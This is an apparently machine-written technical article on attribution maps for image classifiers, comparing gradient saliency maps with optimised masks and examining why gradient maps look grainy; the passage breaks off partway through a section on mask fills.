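# Optimised masks and gradient saliency maps for image classifiers: why smooth masks give less noisy explanations

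## What do a gradient map and a mask measure, and what does "noisy" mean?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one number, the class score, for each class on a fixed list, such as "gazelle" or "street sign". The network computes each score using millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from reading the weights which parts of the image mattered. An attribution map, still often called by its older name, saliency map, is meant to show this. It is an image-sized array whose values represent how much each pixel or region mattered to one class score.

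A gradient map consists of derivatives of the class score and usually looks like static with a faint object in it. A mask is found by searching for a small region whose deletion or retention changes the score most, and it usually looks like a smooth blob.

"Class score" can mean either the logit or the softmax probability. The logit is the raw output of the network's last layer and can take any value. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. The probability of "gazelle" can therefore rise just because the logits of other animals fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the logit for this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, which brought the gradient map to deep image classifiers. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) used the softmax probability in *Interpretable Explanations of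 Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, which introduced the best-known early mask method. A gradient map and a mask shown side by side may thus differ in the score used as well as in the method.

### The gradient map

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. The gradient of the class score contains one derivative for each number, which is the rate at which the score changes as that number changes and the rest stay fixed. Back-propagation, the algorithm also used to train the network, computes all these derivatives in a single backward pass.

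Simonyan and colleagues justified the map with a linear approximation. Close to a given image I₀, the score is S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient at I₀. A small change to a pixel with a large entry in w changes the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

To reduce the three derivatives per pixel to one value, they took the absolute value of each and kept the largest. A pixel with derivatives of 0.02 for red, −0.05 for green and 0.01 for blue gets the value 0.05. This discards the sign, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested in *SmoothGrad* that the loss may do little harm on photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background are both balls, even though their gradients have opposite signs.

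How a gradient map is prepared for display also affects how noisy it looks. A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues found that a map can look almost entirely black unless one caps the values, for instance at the 99th percentile. The maps that Simonyan and colleagues published were already averages over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

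### Masks, fills and the two games

A mask is an array of values from 0 to 1, one per pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, 0 replaces it, and values in between blend the original with the replacement, which is called the fill. Fong and Vedaldi tried three fills: a constant colour, random noise, and a blurred copy of the image. Other methods use generated content. A fill is necessary because a standard classifier takes a number at every pixel and has no way to mark a pixel as missing.

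In the deletion game, a mask and a fill are used to find the smallest region whose removal makes the class score fall. In the preservation game, they are used to find the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is removed. The two regions can differ. For example, if an image contains two dogs, keeping one may be enough to preserve the score for "dog", while lowering the score requires deleting at least part of both.

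Anyone can check the result of such a game by editing the image and running the classifier again. Fong and Vedaldi did this with a photograph of a truck in which a competing method had highlighted the back bumper. When they blurred a box there, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box placed using their own mask suppressed that probability. In another image, of chocolate sauce, their mask highlighted the spoon, and blurring by hand confirmed that the spoon affected the classifier's output more than the jar of sauce did.

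### What the two maps measure: a linear classifier

The difference between the two quantities is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Let the class score be f(x) = w·x + b, where x lists the pixel values of a grey-scale image, w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. The derivative of f with respect to pixel i is w_i, so the gradient map is w for every image.

Now multiply the image by a mask m, so that deleted pixels turn black (value 0). The score becomes the sum of w_i m_i x_i, plus b. Its derivative with respect to m_i is w_i x_i, which does depend on the image. Take four pixels with weights 3, −2, 1 and 0, and two images:

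| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, either image (w) | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Image A (x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mask derivative, image A (w × x) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Image B (x) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Mask derivative, image B (w × x) | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Pixel 1 has the largest gradient in both images. In image A it is already black, so painting it black changes nothing, and its mask derivative is zero. In image B it is white, and painting it black lowers the score by 3 points.

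Simonyan and colleagues used the same linear model to motivate their method, and interpreted the size of each weight in w as the importance of the corresponding pixel. Fong and Vedaldi used the model as a counterexample, because a map that is identical for every image doesn't show what mattered in a particular one. Both interpretations are correct because they concern different quantities. The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, whereas the mask derivative gives the effect of removing the pixel's content. In a linear model, the mask derivative is exact even for full removal.

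Removing a pixel always means replacing it with some other value. If that value is μ instead of black, the mask derivative becomes w_i(x_i − μ). With a white fill (μ = 1), the derivative for pixel 1 of image A changes from 0 to −3, the largest magnitude in that image, because painting the pixel white raises the score by 3. A similar dependence affects maps that multiply gradients by pixel values. Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that if black is encoded as 0, such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, concludes that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and recommends that researchers report the reference they used along with the map.

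Deep networks are not linear, so the effect of removing pixels can differ more from the effect of changing them slightly. Suppose two pixels each carry enough evidence for a class, and the score is the smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the pixels' brightnesses from 0 (black) to 1 (white). When both pixels are white, the score is 1 and doesn't change if either one darkens a little, so both derivatives are zero and the gradient map is blank. Deleting one pixel also leaves the score at 1, but deleting both lowers it to 0. A search over masks can therefore find the pair, provided that it does not start on the flat part of the function. Fong and Vedaldi considered the ability to judge regions jointly an advantage of their method over older ones that cover fixed patches of the image.

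### Optimised masks use gradients too

Optimised masks, like gradient saliency maps, are computed using gradients. Fong and Vedaldi found their masks by gradient descent, by default over 300 steps, and described the procedure under the heading "Iterated gradients". Textbooks often sort attribution methods into those that perturb the image and those that compute gradients, as Christoph Molnar does in *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning. This division is a helpful introduction, but readers could wrongly conclude from it that masks look clean because they avoid gradients.

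The chain rule closely relates the mask search to gradient maps. With a constant fill, the derivative of the class score with respect to a pixel's mask value is a sum over the three colours. Each term is the ordinary gradient at that pixel, taken at the partly deleted image, times the difference between the pixel and the fill. Each step of the search computes a new gradient at an edited image and uses it to adjust the mask.

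Specialists classify the method in different ways. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) listed it among the extensions of gradient methods. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted it among 26 methods that simulate removing features, and remarked that the usual categories are loose collections whose members seldom share a precise mechanism. They drew a distinction that is more useful here, between a gradient, which corresponds to an infinitesimal perturbation of the input, and a removal method, which takes features away.

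Unlike computing a gradient map, optimising a mask uses derivatives with respect to the mask and accumulates them over many steps, under constraints on the mask's size and shape. A smooth result could reflect how the classifier responds to the deletion of whole regions, or the constraints could have imposed the smoothness.

### Four meanings of "noisy"

Smilkov and colleagues called gradient maps "visually noisy" because the highlighted pixels seem randomly selected to a human eye. They added that one cannot know beforehand whether the noise reflects something true about the network. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still described this as uncertain. Part of the difficulty is that "noisy" covers at least four different complaints.

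**Grain** is rapid variation from one pixel to the next, and it can be measured by spatial frequency. A row of 224 pixels that alternates between light and dark at every pixel completes 112 cycles, the most that a row of this length can hold. A row that brightens gradually from dark edges to a light middle completes one cycle. Any map is a sum of such waves at different frequencies and orientations, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each. A grainy map has much of its power at high spatial frequencies. A low-pass filter, such as a blur, weakens the high-frequency waves and keeps the low-frequency ones.

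Muzellec and colleagues measured this with a single number. They averaged the Fourier amplitudes of attribution maps over 1,000 images, plotted them against frequency and took the slope of a fitted straight line. The line slopes downward, and the closer it is to flat, the grainier the maps. Maps from gradient methods had more high-frequency power than maps from methods that only query the classifier's output. However, a crisp outline also needs high frequencies, so the slope alone cannot distinguish noise from fine detail.

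"Frequency" has a second meaning in this literature. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, proved that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies. In their paper, frequency describes how rapidly the classifier's output fluctuates as a single pixel's brightness increases. They warned readers against confusing this with the spatial frequency used in image processing. Their theorem does not by itself imply that neighbouring pixels will get different values.

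**Response away from the object** is the complaint that the map has high values in background areas such as sky or grass. Fong and Vedaldi showed gradient maps with strong responses in regions that seem irrelevant. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), Kim, Seo and colleagues tested this by replacing the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10-by-10 patch of random values. The patch carried no information about the class. A network trained on these images reached about the same test accuracy as one trained on the originals, but its gradient maps were not zero on the patch.

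A non-zero derivative means that the score does move when the patch changes slightly. The result therefore supports the claim that this network had not learned to ignore the patch entirely, even though the patch is useless for telling the classes apart. Kim and colleagues took it as evidence for a broader claim, that gradient maps can be untruthful. A response to the background can also reveal something new about what a network has learned, as with the spoon beside the chocolate sauce.

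**Instability** means that the map changes a lot when the image changes imperceptibly. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image gradually, by so little that the first and last versions look the same to a person, and the network classified every version correctly. The derivatives for a single pixel still varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) distinguishes instability from visual clutter, and notes that gradient-based maps can be manipulated without changing the predicted label.

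**Lack of faithfulness** means that the map disagrees with what the classifier's output depends on. It is the most serious of the four complaints and the only one that researchers can't detect by looking at the map, so they need a test. Different tests check different kinds of dependence. An insertion test, for example, reveals the pixels in order of attributed importance and records how quickly the classifier's confidence rises.

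A map can have one of these faults without the others. If the linear classifier's weights alternate between 0 and 1 in a checkerboard pattern, its gradient map is as grainy as a map can be. But the map is stable, because it is the same for every image, and it predicts exactly how the score responds to any change in the pixels. A soft blob in the centre of the frame, used for every image, has no grain and is just as stable, but it does not depend on the classifier at all. It will still land on the object fairly often, because photographers tend to put things in the middle. Fong and Vedaldi reported a pointing game on about 20,000 everyday photographs, which checks whether the highest point of a map lies on the object. Always pointing at the centre succeeded 27.9% of the time, against 36.4% for gradient maps.

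Real methods come apart in the same way. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, measured all four properties separately while testing a new method of their own. Three older methods from their comparison are enough to make the point. Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, and IDGI is a variant that weights each pixel by its squared gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image with random noise added. For ResNet101, a standard convolutional network, the results were these:

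| Method | Low grain (LINV-C, higher is better) | Overlap with the object (IoU, higher is better) | Instability (max sensitivity, lower is better) | Insertion test (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 6.6 | 0.078 | 0.687 | 0.395 |
| SmoothGrad | 10.1 | 0.129 | 0.139 | 0.183 |
| IDGI | 9.4 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.492 |

LINV-C runs a small filter over the map and takes the negative logarithm of the variance of the filter's output. The filter gives zero on flat areas and even slopes, and a large value on a checkerboard. SmoothGrad scored 3.5 points higher than Integrated Gradients, which corresponds to a variance about 3,500 times lower. SmoothGrad was also steadier and overlapped better with the object, but its insertion score was less than half that of Integrated Gradients. IDGI did best on insertion and worst on overlap.

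The grain and instability columns can be compared safely between methods only when the maps share a scale, because both formulas use the map's raw values. Dividing a map by ten raises its LINV-C by 2 and cuts its measured instability to a tenth, although the picture stays the same. On a measure of instability that corrects for scale, SmoothGrad scored worse than Integrated Gradients on this network (102 against 30). Myana and colleagues warned that low noise and high stability do not guarantee faithfulness.

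Some instability is legitimate, because a faithful map has to change when the classifier's own response changes. Myana and colleagues separate this part of the change from the part that the attribution method adds.

A different kind of test checks whether a map depends on the trained network at all. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) cites this test as showing that attractive maps can fail to reflect a model's parameters. According to Molnar's summary in *Saliency Maps*, the raw gradient map passed and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the backward pass, failed. Guided Backpropagation had produced the sharpest pictures in the side-by-side comparison by Smilkov and colleagues.

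## Why do raw gradient maps look noisy?

Researchers have offered five explanations for the noise. The classifier may really be sensitive to scattered pixels, in which case the maps are accurate. The derivatives may change sharply when the image changes too little to see. The class score may have levelled off, which leaves important pixels with small derivatives. Irrelevant features may pass through the network's activation functions. The layers that shrink the image inside the network may add a fine pattern to the derivatives.

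Kim and colleagues complained in 2019 that many attribution methods rested on the claims about jumping derivatives and saturation, although nobody had rigorously verified either. If a method makes maps look cleaner, that is weak evidence for the explanation behind it, because blurring a map makes it look cleaner whatever caused the noise. Better evidence comes from experiments that examine the gradient itself, or that alter the network and measure how the gradient changes.

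### The gradient is an exact derivative

Back-propagation computes a gradient map exactly, apart from rounding, by applying the chain rule to the network's formula. Running it twice on the same image gives the same map, so the map's "noise" is not noise in the usual sense of measurement error that varies between readings.

Smilkov and colleagues therefore listed as one possible explanation that the maps are faithful, and that pixels scattered seemingly at random are central to the network's decision. But a pixel can have a large derivative without being central. Suppose the derivatives in a region of 10,000 pixels alternate between 0.051 and −0.049 in a checkerboard, and the score is linear over the range of interest. The map of this region shows a strong checkerboard. If every pixel brightens by 0.1, the positive and negative derivatives almost cancel, and the score rises by only 1 point.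 If each pixel instead changes by 0.1 in the direction that increases the score, the score rises by 50 points.

The checkerboard therefore doesn't matter when the lighting changes, but it is decisive when a change is designed to exploit it. Because the gradient is exact, the grain is real local sensitivity. That still leaves open which changes to the image we should care about and why neighbouring pixels differ in sensitivity.

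### Derivatives that jump over invisible distances

Most of the convolutional networks in these experiments use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear. Its gradient is constant within each linear region, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes, but can jump at the border between two regions.

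*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) has an example with two units, where the score is ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x) and each w holds one weight per pixel. If w₁·x is 2 and w₂·x is −0.001, the second unit is off and the gradient map is just w₁. A tiny change to the image that raises w₂·x to 0.001 turns the map into w₁ + w₂, although the second unit adds only 0.001 to the score.

The best-known evidence that this happens in a real classifier comes from Smilkov and colleagues, who plotted one pixel's derivatives while gradually adding a single sample of random noise to an image. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, too small to see. They suggested that the grain in gradient maps may come from "essentially meaningless local variations" of this kind, but called the idea a conjecture and asked for further evidence. The plot follows one pixel of one image along one line, and it divides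 each derivative by the largest entry in the gradient, which can itself change along the line.

A theoretical result often cited in support comes from research on why very deep networks are hard to train. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied networks with random weights that map one number to another, with 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

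Balduzzi and colleagues base their explanation on paths through the network. The derivative of a ReLU network is the sum, over all active paths from the input to the output, of the product of the weights along each path. A path is active if every unit along it is active. They assumed that each of two inputs activates half the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are active for both. A unit that is active for the first input then has a one-in-two chance of being active for the second. Over L layers, the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common falls to 1/2^L, and they proved that the correlation between the two derivatives falls at the same rate. The correlation is 0.25 for two layers, about 0.001 for ten, and less than one in ten million for 24.

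This effect is weaker in residual networks, where shortcuts add a layer's input to its output. With suitable rescaling, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. For a 100-layer residual network, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 if each layer's contribution is multiplied by 0.1, and a correlation of 0.1 if it is not scaled down. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images, Balduzzi and colleagues found that similarities between the gradients of different images faded quickly with depth in plain networks but were still visible at 50 layers in residual networks.

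Attribution researchers still cite this work; for example, *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) gives shattering as a reason why gradient-based maps can be inconsistent or unstable. But the link between shattering and grainy maps of a trained classifier is less direct than such citations suggest. The theorem applies to random initial weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. The assumption about shared units also fails for an image and an imperceptibly altered copy, because they activate nearly the same units. If shattering were the main cause of the grain, residual networks should have much cleaner maps, but the maps of ResNet50, a residual network, are a standard example of grain.

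Unstable gradients also do not necessarily produce grainy maps. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how the gradient differs between inputs, whereas grain is variation between neighbouring pixels in one map. Their one-dimensional model has no neighbouring pixels. A classifier's score could, for example, depend only on the image's average brightness, through a function that zigzags up and down. Every pixel would then have the same derivative, so the map would have no grain, yet a slight increase in brightness could flip the whole map from positive to negative. Explaining grain by unstable gradients therefore also requires showing that the derivatives at neighbouring pixels change by different amounts.

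*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem that connects the two meanings of "frequency". For data in which neighbouring values are strongly correlated, as in photographs, a network whose output changes more sharply as pixel values vary also has a gradient map with more power at high spatial frequencies. The proof considers one training image and one explained image, and uses a linear approximation around a single sharp change, so it describes a mechanism more than a full classifier.

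Their experiment is more persuasive. They smoothed the ReLU's kink by convolving the function with a Gaussian, and trained networks that differed only in how sharp the kink was. They measured grain as "expected frequency", the sum of the map's power at each spatial frequency, weighted by that frequency. They trained from ten random starts on each of four image sets: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and a ten-class subset of ImageNet at two resolutions. On average, expected frequency rose as the activation function approached the standard ReLU.

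This is good evidence that the kinks contribute to the grain, but not that the variations are meaningless. Mehrpanah and colleagues interpret the grain as a sign that the network relies on high-frequency information. On their account, the standard network's grainy map and the rounded network's cleaner map accurately describe two different functions.

### Saturation

A pixel can matter to the score and still have a derivative of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates this with a network that has one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x):

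| x | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| f(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative of f | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raising x from 0 to 2 raised f from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0 because the function has saturated, or flattened out, around that input.

Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by averaging the derivative along a path and multiplying by the distance. From 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the average of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in f. If the path starts at 1.5 instead, the method gives 0. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* treats this dependence on the starting point as a potential drawback.

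Saturation occurs in large classifiers. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) dimmed 30 random ImageNet photographs by multiplying their pixel values by a factor between 0 and 1, and compared the activations inside the Inception network with those for the undimmed image. In the deepest Inception layer (50,176 units), the activation vector hardly changed direction for any factor above 0.6, with a cosine distance below 0.01.

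However, saturation explains missing signal better than it explains noise, because a region where every derivative is zero is perfectly smooth. Saturation can also leave the displayed map unchanged. In a two-class classifier whose class score is the softmax probability p, the gradient of the score is p(1 − p) times the difference between the gradients of the two logits. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, so every derivative shrinks about 25-fold relative to the logit gradients. Once rescaled for display, the map would look the same as before.

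Saturation affects the map when it shrinks the derivatives of some pixels more than others. Suppose the derivatives on an object are around 1 and those in the background fluctuate between −0.05 and 0.05, so the background looks black. If the evidence from the object saturates and its derivatives drop to 0.05, rescaling makes the background as bright as the object. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* claims that this is why gradients highlight irrelevant features, and gives a photograph of a fireboat as an example. Even in this case, saturation only makes the background fluctuations visible, and something else must cause them.

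### Irrelevant features that pass through ReLUs

Kim and colleagues attributed the noise to a different source, the network's failure to filter out irrelevant features on the forward pass. On the backward pass, a ReLU multiplies the incoming derivative by 1 if its input was positive, however small, and by 0 otherwise. If a patch of grass produces even weakly positive inputs in every layer, derivatives can pass from the class score back to the grass, and its pixels will generally have non-zero derivatives.

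Kim and colleagues' main evidence was that gradient maps were not zero on the random patch in the CIFAR-10 images. They used the same patch in every image when they compared attribution methods on this task, which affects what the result can show.

Let c be the fixed pixel values of the patch, and w the weights on those pixels in a linear classifier trained on such images. The patch adds the constant w·c to every score, which the bias could do equally well. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its pixel's value, so training can change w only by multiples of c. The part of the random initial weights orthogonal to c stays unchanged, unless the training procedure also shrinks unused weights. These leftover random weights then appear as grain on the patch in the gradient map.

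Convolutional networks give a further reason to expect non-zero derivatives. They apply the same filters everywhere, so filters learned for the rest of the image also respond to the patch. In both cases, altering the patch would change the score, so the gradients there are accurate, although Kim and colleagues took them as a sign that gradient maps can be untruthful. One could check this directly by altering the patch slightly and seeing whether the score changes by the amount the gradient predicts.

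A second experiment by Kim and colleagues is more relevant because it tests what the trained network uses. They outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images, ten from each class. They then blanked out either the background or the object activations in the intermediate layers, in random order, and averaged the results over 50 random orders. They measured the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the other nine logits. Blanking out object features reduced this margin more than blanking out background features.

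Object features therefore mattered more to this network, but background features still had some effect. The experiment also removes whole features, whereas a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes. Kim and colleagues also looked at the activations and judged by eye that the network retained background features about as readily as object features. They left measuring this to future work.

Kim and colleagues observed an effect that could explain how a weakly relevant background ends up as bright as the object. In the Inception V4 network, the derivatives for the background were relatively small in the layers near the output and grew on the way back to the image. They attributed this growth to repeated multiplication through the layers. Their method, RectGrad, discards weakly contributing units at every layer to prevent it.

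*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) reports a related test on images made of two blocks, one with a handwritten digit and the other with a square pattern that doesn't help distinguish the classes. The gradients of normally trained networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks with the same architectures highlighted only the digit. One of the architectures, ResNet18, has the same ReLUs however it is trained, so open ReLUs don't make the leak inevitable. It also depends on what the network learns.

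Irrelevant features explain why gradient maps show responses away from the object. They explain the maps' graininess less well, because the derivatives across a stretch of sky could in principle be non-zero but vary smoothly.

### Max-pooling and striding

The fifth explanation is about grain specifically. Convolutional networks shrink the image in stages. They can do this with max-pooling, which replaces each small block of values with its largest value, or average-pooling, which uses the mean.

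The two operations treat derivatives very differently on the backward pass. Max-pooling sends the whole derivative to the unit that had the largest value and nothing to the others, because a small change to the others would not affect the output. Average-pooling divides the derivative equally. The table below shows six neighbouring units pooled in pairs, when each pooled output has a derivative of 0.8:

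| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value on the forward pass | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Derivative with max-pooling | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Derivative with average-pooling | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Even when the derivatives from the layer above are uniform, max-pooling turns them into a high-frequency pattern that switches on and off over one or two units.

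Striding has a similar effect. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two positions at a time. If the filter is three units wide, it covers units 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Units 3 and 5 contribute to two outputs and unit 4 to only one. With equal filter weights and equal derivatives from the layer above, unit 3 receives twice the derivative of unit 4, and this pattern repeats across the image regardless of its content.

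Muzellec and colleagues traced this effect through real networks in the 2024 revision of their paper. They computed the gradient at each layer of ResNet50, from the output back to the image, and measured how grainy it was by the slope of its Fourier spectrum. The slope became abruptly flatter at each step where the network changes resolution and stayed fairly stable in between. The gradients also showed a checkerboard pattern after these steps.

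An untrained ResNet50 showed much the same pattern, so training cannot be its cause. Replacing max-pooling and strided convolutions with average-pooling clearly reduced the high-frequency power in the gradients but did not eliminate it.

Muzellec and colleagues warned that slopes in different blocks of ResNet50 are not comparable, because the image size differs between blocks, and this makes the jumps hard to interpret. Comparisons between networks at the same layer avoid that problem. The modified ResNet50 also replaced pooling and striding together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The same analysis on VGG16 isolates the effect of pooling, because this older network shrinks the image only by max-pooling. Max-pooling raised the high-frequency power, which the convolutions that followed partly smoothed away, and average-pooling lowered it.

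These results make max-pooling the best-documented source of grain in convolutional networks, but they do not show that the grain misrepresents the network. With max-pooling, the score responds to the unit with the largest value in each pooling window and not to its neighbours. Replacing the pooling layers gives a smoother gradient, but that gradient describes a different classifier.

### Testing whether the grain matters

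Muzellec and colleagues argued that the high-frequency part of the gradient carries no information. They tested this with the first-order Taylor approximation, f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f(x), which uses the gradient at x to predict the score after a small step ε. They compared the prediction error of the full gradient with that of the gradient without its high frequencies.

The error stayed close to its original value, even with only the lowest frequencies left in the gradient. It should have grown substantially if the fine structure mattered for the steps tested. A gradient of zeros, a gradient with its entries shuffled, and random noise all did worse. In two further networks, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the zero and shuffled gradients had about ten times the error of the most heavily filtered gradient. Smooth random blobs had at least twice that gradient's error. These controls rule out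 the possibility that the steps were too large for any gradient to help.

The test's result depends on the direction of the steps. If h is the removed part of the gradient, leaving it out changes the prediction for a step ε by h·ε. For a smooth step, such as a gradual change in lighting, this change is close to zero however large h is, because the contributions from h's fine positive and negative entries cancel. They cancel only partly for a random step, and not at all for a step that follows the sign of each entry of h.

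In a space with so many dimensions, a chosen step can change the score far more than a random step of the same size. Suppose h has n entries of equal size, and each pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount. The typical effect on the score grows with √n if the directions are random, and with n if they match the signs of h. The ratio between the two effects is therefore √n, or about 388 for an image with 150,528 values. A component that changes the score by 0.01 on a typical random step could change it by 3.9 on a step of the same size chosen to match its signs, as long as the linear approximation holds.

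Adversarial examples are images that somebody has altered with chosen, imperceptible changes to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The fast gradient sign method, which Kim and colleagues used in another of their experiments, creates them by moving every pixel value by the same small amount according to the sign of its derivative. This method uses the fine detail in the gradient that a low-pass filter removes.

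A classifier can therefore have a small Taylor error for random steps and still be very sensitive to high-frequency changes. The small error supports only the narrower claim that the coarse part of the gradient is enough to predict how the score responds to typical small perturbations. To test whether the fine part is uninformative in general, one could compare a step along the signs of the full gradient with a step of the same size along the signs of the filtered gradient. In the earlier checkerboard example, the first step would raise the score by 50 points and the second by 1.

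This also clarifies the disagreement with Mehrpanah and colleagues, who regard the grain as evidence of what the network relies on. Someone interested only in smooth changes can ignore the grain, but it is the most relevant part of the map for someone who wants to know how an attacker could manipulate the classifier.

### Which explanations are compatible

Most of the explanations can be true together, because they describe different parts of one calculation. In a ReLU network, a pixel's derivative is exactly the sum over all active paths from that pixel to the score. A small change to the image can open or close paths, which makes the sum jump. Weak positive responses keep paths from the background open. Max-pooling closes all paths through a block except those through the largest unit. When two units are nearly tied, a tiny change to the image can switch which one is largest, so max-pooling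 contributes to instability as well as to grain. Saturation reduces the sum for pixels whose evidence is no longer needed.

The explanations conflict over how much of the grain the network learns. The similar spectra of trained and untrained networks indicate that a large part comes from the architecture, since an untrained network's grain can't reflect learned features. In the two-block experiment, however, responses to irrelevant regions disappeared when the training changed and the architecture did not, which suggests that these responses depend on training. It is plausible that pooling, striding and kinks produce much of the fine texture, while training has more influence on which regions respond. An experiment could measure the share of each by independently varying the pooling, activation function and training of one network.

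### Vision transformers

Many recent image classifiers are vision transformers. A standard vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then mix the tokens, using weights computed from the tokens. These networks have no max-pooling and commonly replace the ReLU with smooth functions such as GELU, so they lack two of the main sources of grain in the gradient maps of convolutional networks.

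Muzellec and colleagues found that removing high frequencies improved the maps of their vision transformer less than those of their convolutional networks. They attributed this to the transformer's smoother gradients and its lack of max-pooling and striding. The second reason is only partly right, because a standard vision transformer has one large stride at its input. Cutting an image into patches is equivalent to a convolution whose stride equals the patch width. Adjacent pixels on opposite sides of a patch border therefore enter the network through different tokens and different weights.

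Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, identify both this step and the way attention routes information between patches as sources of grid-like patterns in pixel-level maps of vision transformers. The patterns are stable across images and resemble the alternation that striding produces in a convolutional network, at the scale of a patch.

Wróbel and colleagues also show how derivatives can fluctuate in a network without kinks. They write each layer as an operation that depends on the input and acts on it. In one dimension, this is F(x) = a(x)·x, and its derivative is a(x) + a′(x)·x. The first term is the operation itself, and the second reflects how the operation changes with the input.

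The second term can dominate even when the operation barely varies. For example, a(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x) always stays within 1% of 1. Near x = 1, the layer returns almost exactly its input, but its derivative swings between about −9 and 11. Attention and normalisation both have this form, because attention weights depend on the tokens they multiply and normalisation rescales each token by a factor that depends on that token. The explanation based on rapidly fluctuating derivatives can therefore also apply to vision transformers, with input-dependent operations in place of ReLU kinks.

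*DAVE* discards the second term and averages the rest over slightly rotated and perturbed copies of the image. The discarded term is part of the true derivative, so leaving it out is a choice about what to explain. Wróbel and colleagues say they want to explain the transformation behind a prediction, not its sensitivity to infinitesimal changes in the input.

The other explanations apply to vision transformers to varying degrees. Saturation can occur in any network whose score flattens out. The argument about irrelevant features needs some adjustment because GELU, unlike ReLU, lets part of the derivative through for most negative inputs, and attention can connect any two patches. Background patches therefore have more routes to the score than in the ReLU networks that Kim and colleagues studied.

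The Swin transformer computes attention within local windows, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports that Swin's gradient maps have a fine texture aligned with those windows. This texture is consistent with derivatives flowing mainly within each window, but the paper presents it as a visual observation and did not measure the effect.

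## How is a mask over an image optimised?

A search over masks needs rules about the mask's size and shape. Fong and Vedaldi wrote these rules as penalties added to the class score. Their 2019 follow-up method, extremal perturbations, fixes the mask's area in advance and allows only smooth masks.

### Three ways to delete a pixel

Let x₀ be the original image, u the position of a pixel, and m(u) the mask's value there, where 1 means keep and 0 means delete. Fong and Vedaldi write Φ(x₀; m) for the edited image. With a constant fill or a noise fill, each pixel of the edited image is a blend:

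- Constant: m(u)·x₀(u) + (1 − m(u))·μ₀
- Noise: m(u)·x₀(u) + (1 − m(u))·η(u)

Here μ₀ is an average colour and η(u) is a random value drawn separately for each pixel from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For example, if a grey-scale pixel has brightness 0.8, the mask value is 0.25 and μ₀ is 0.4, then the edited pixel has brightness 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5.

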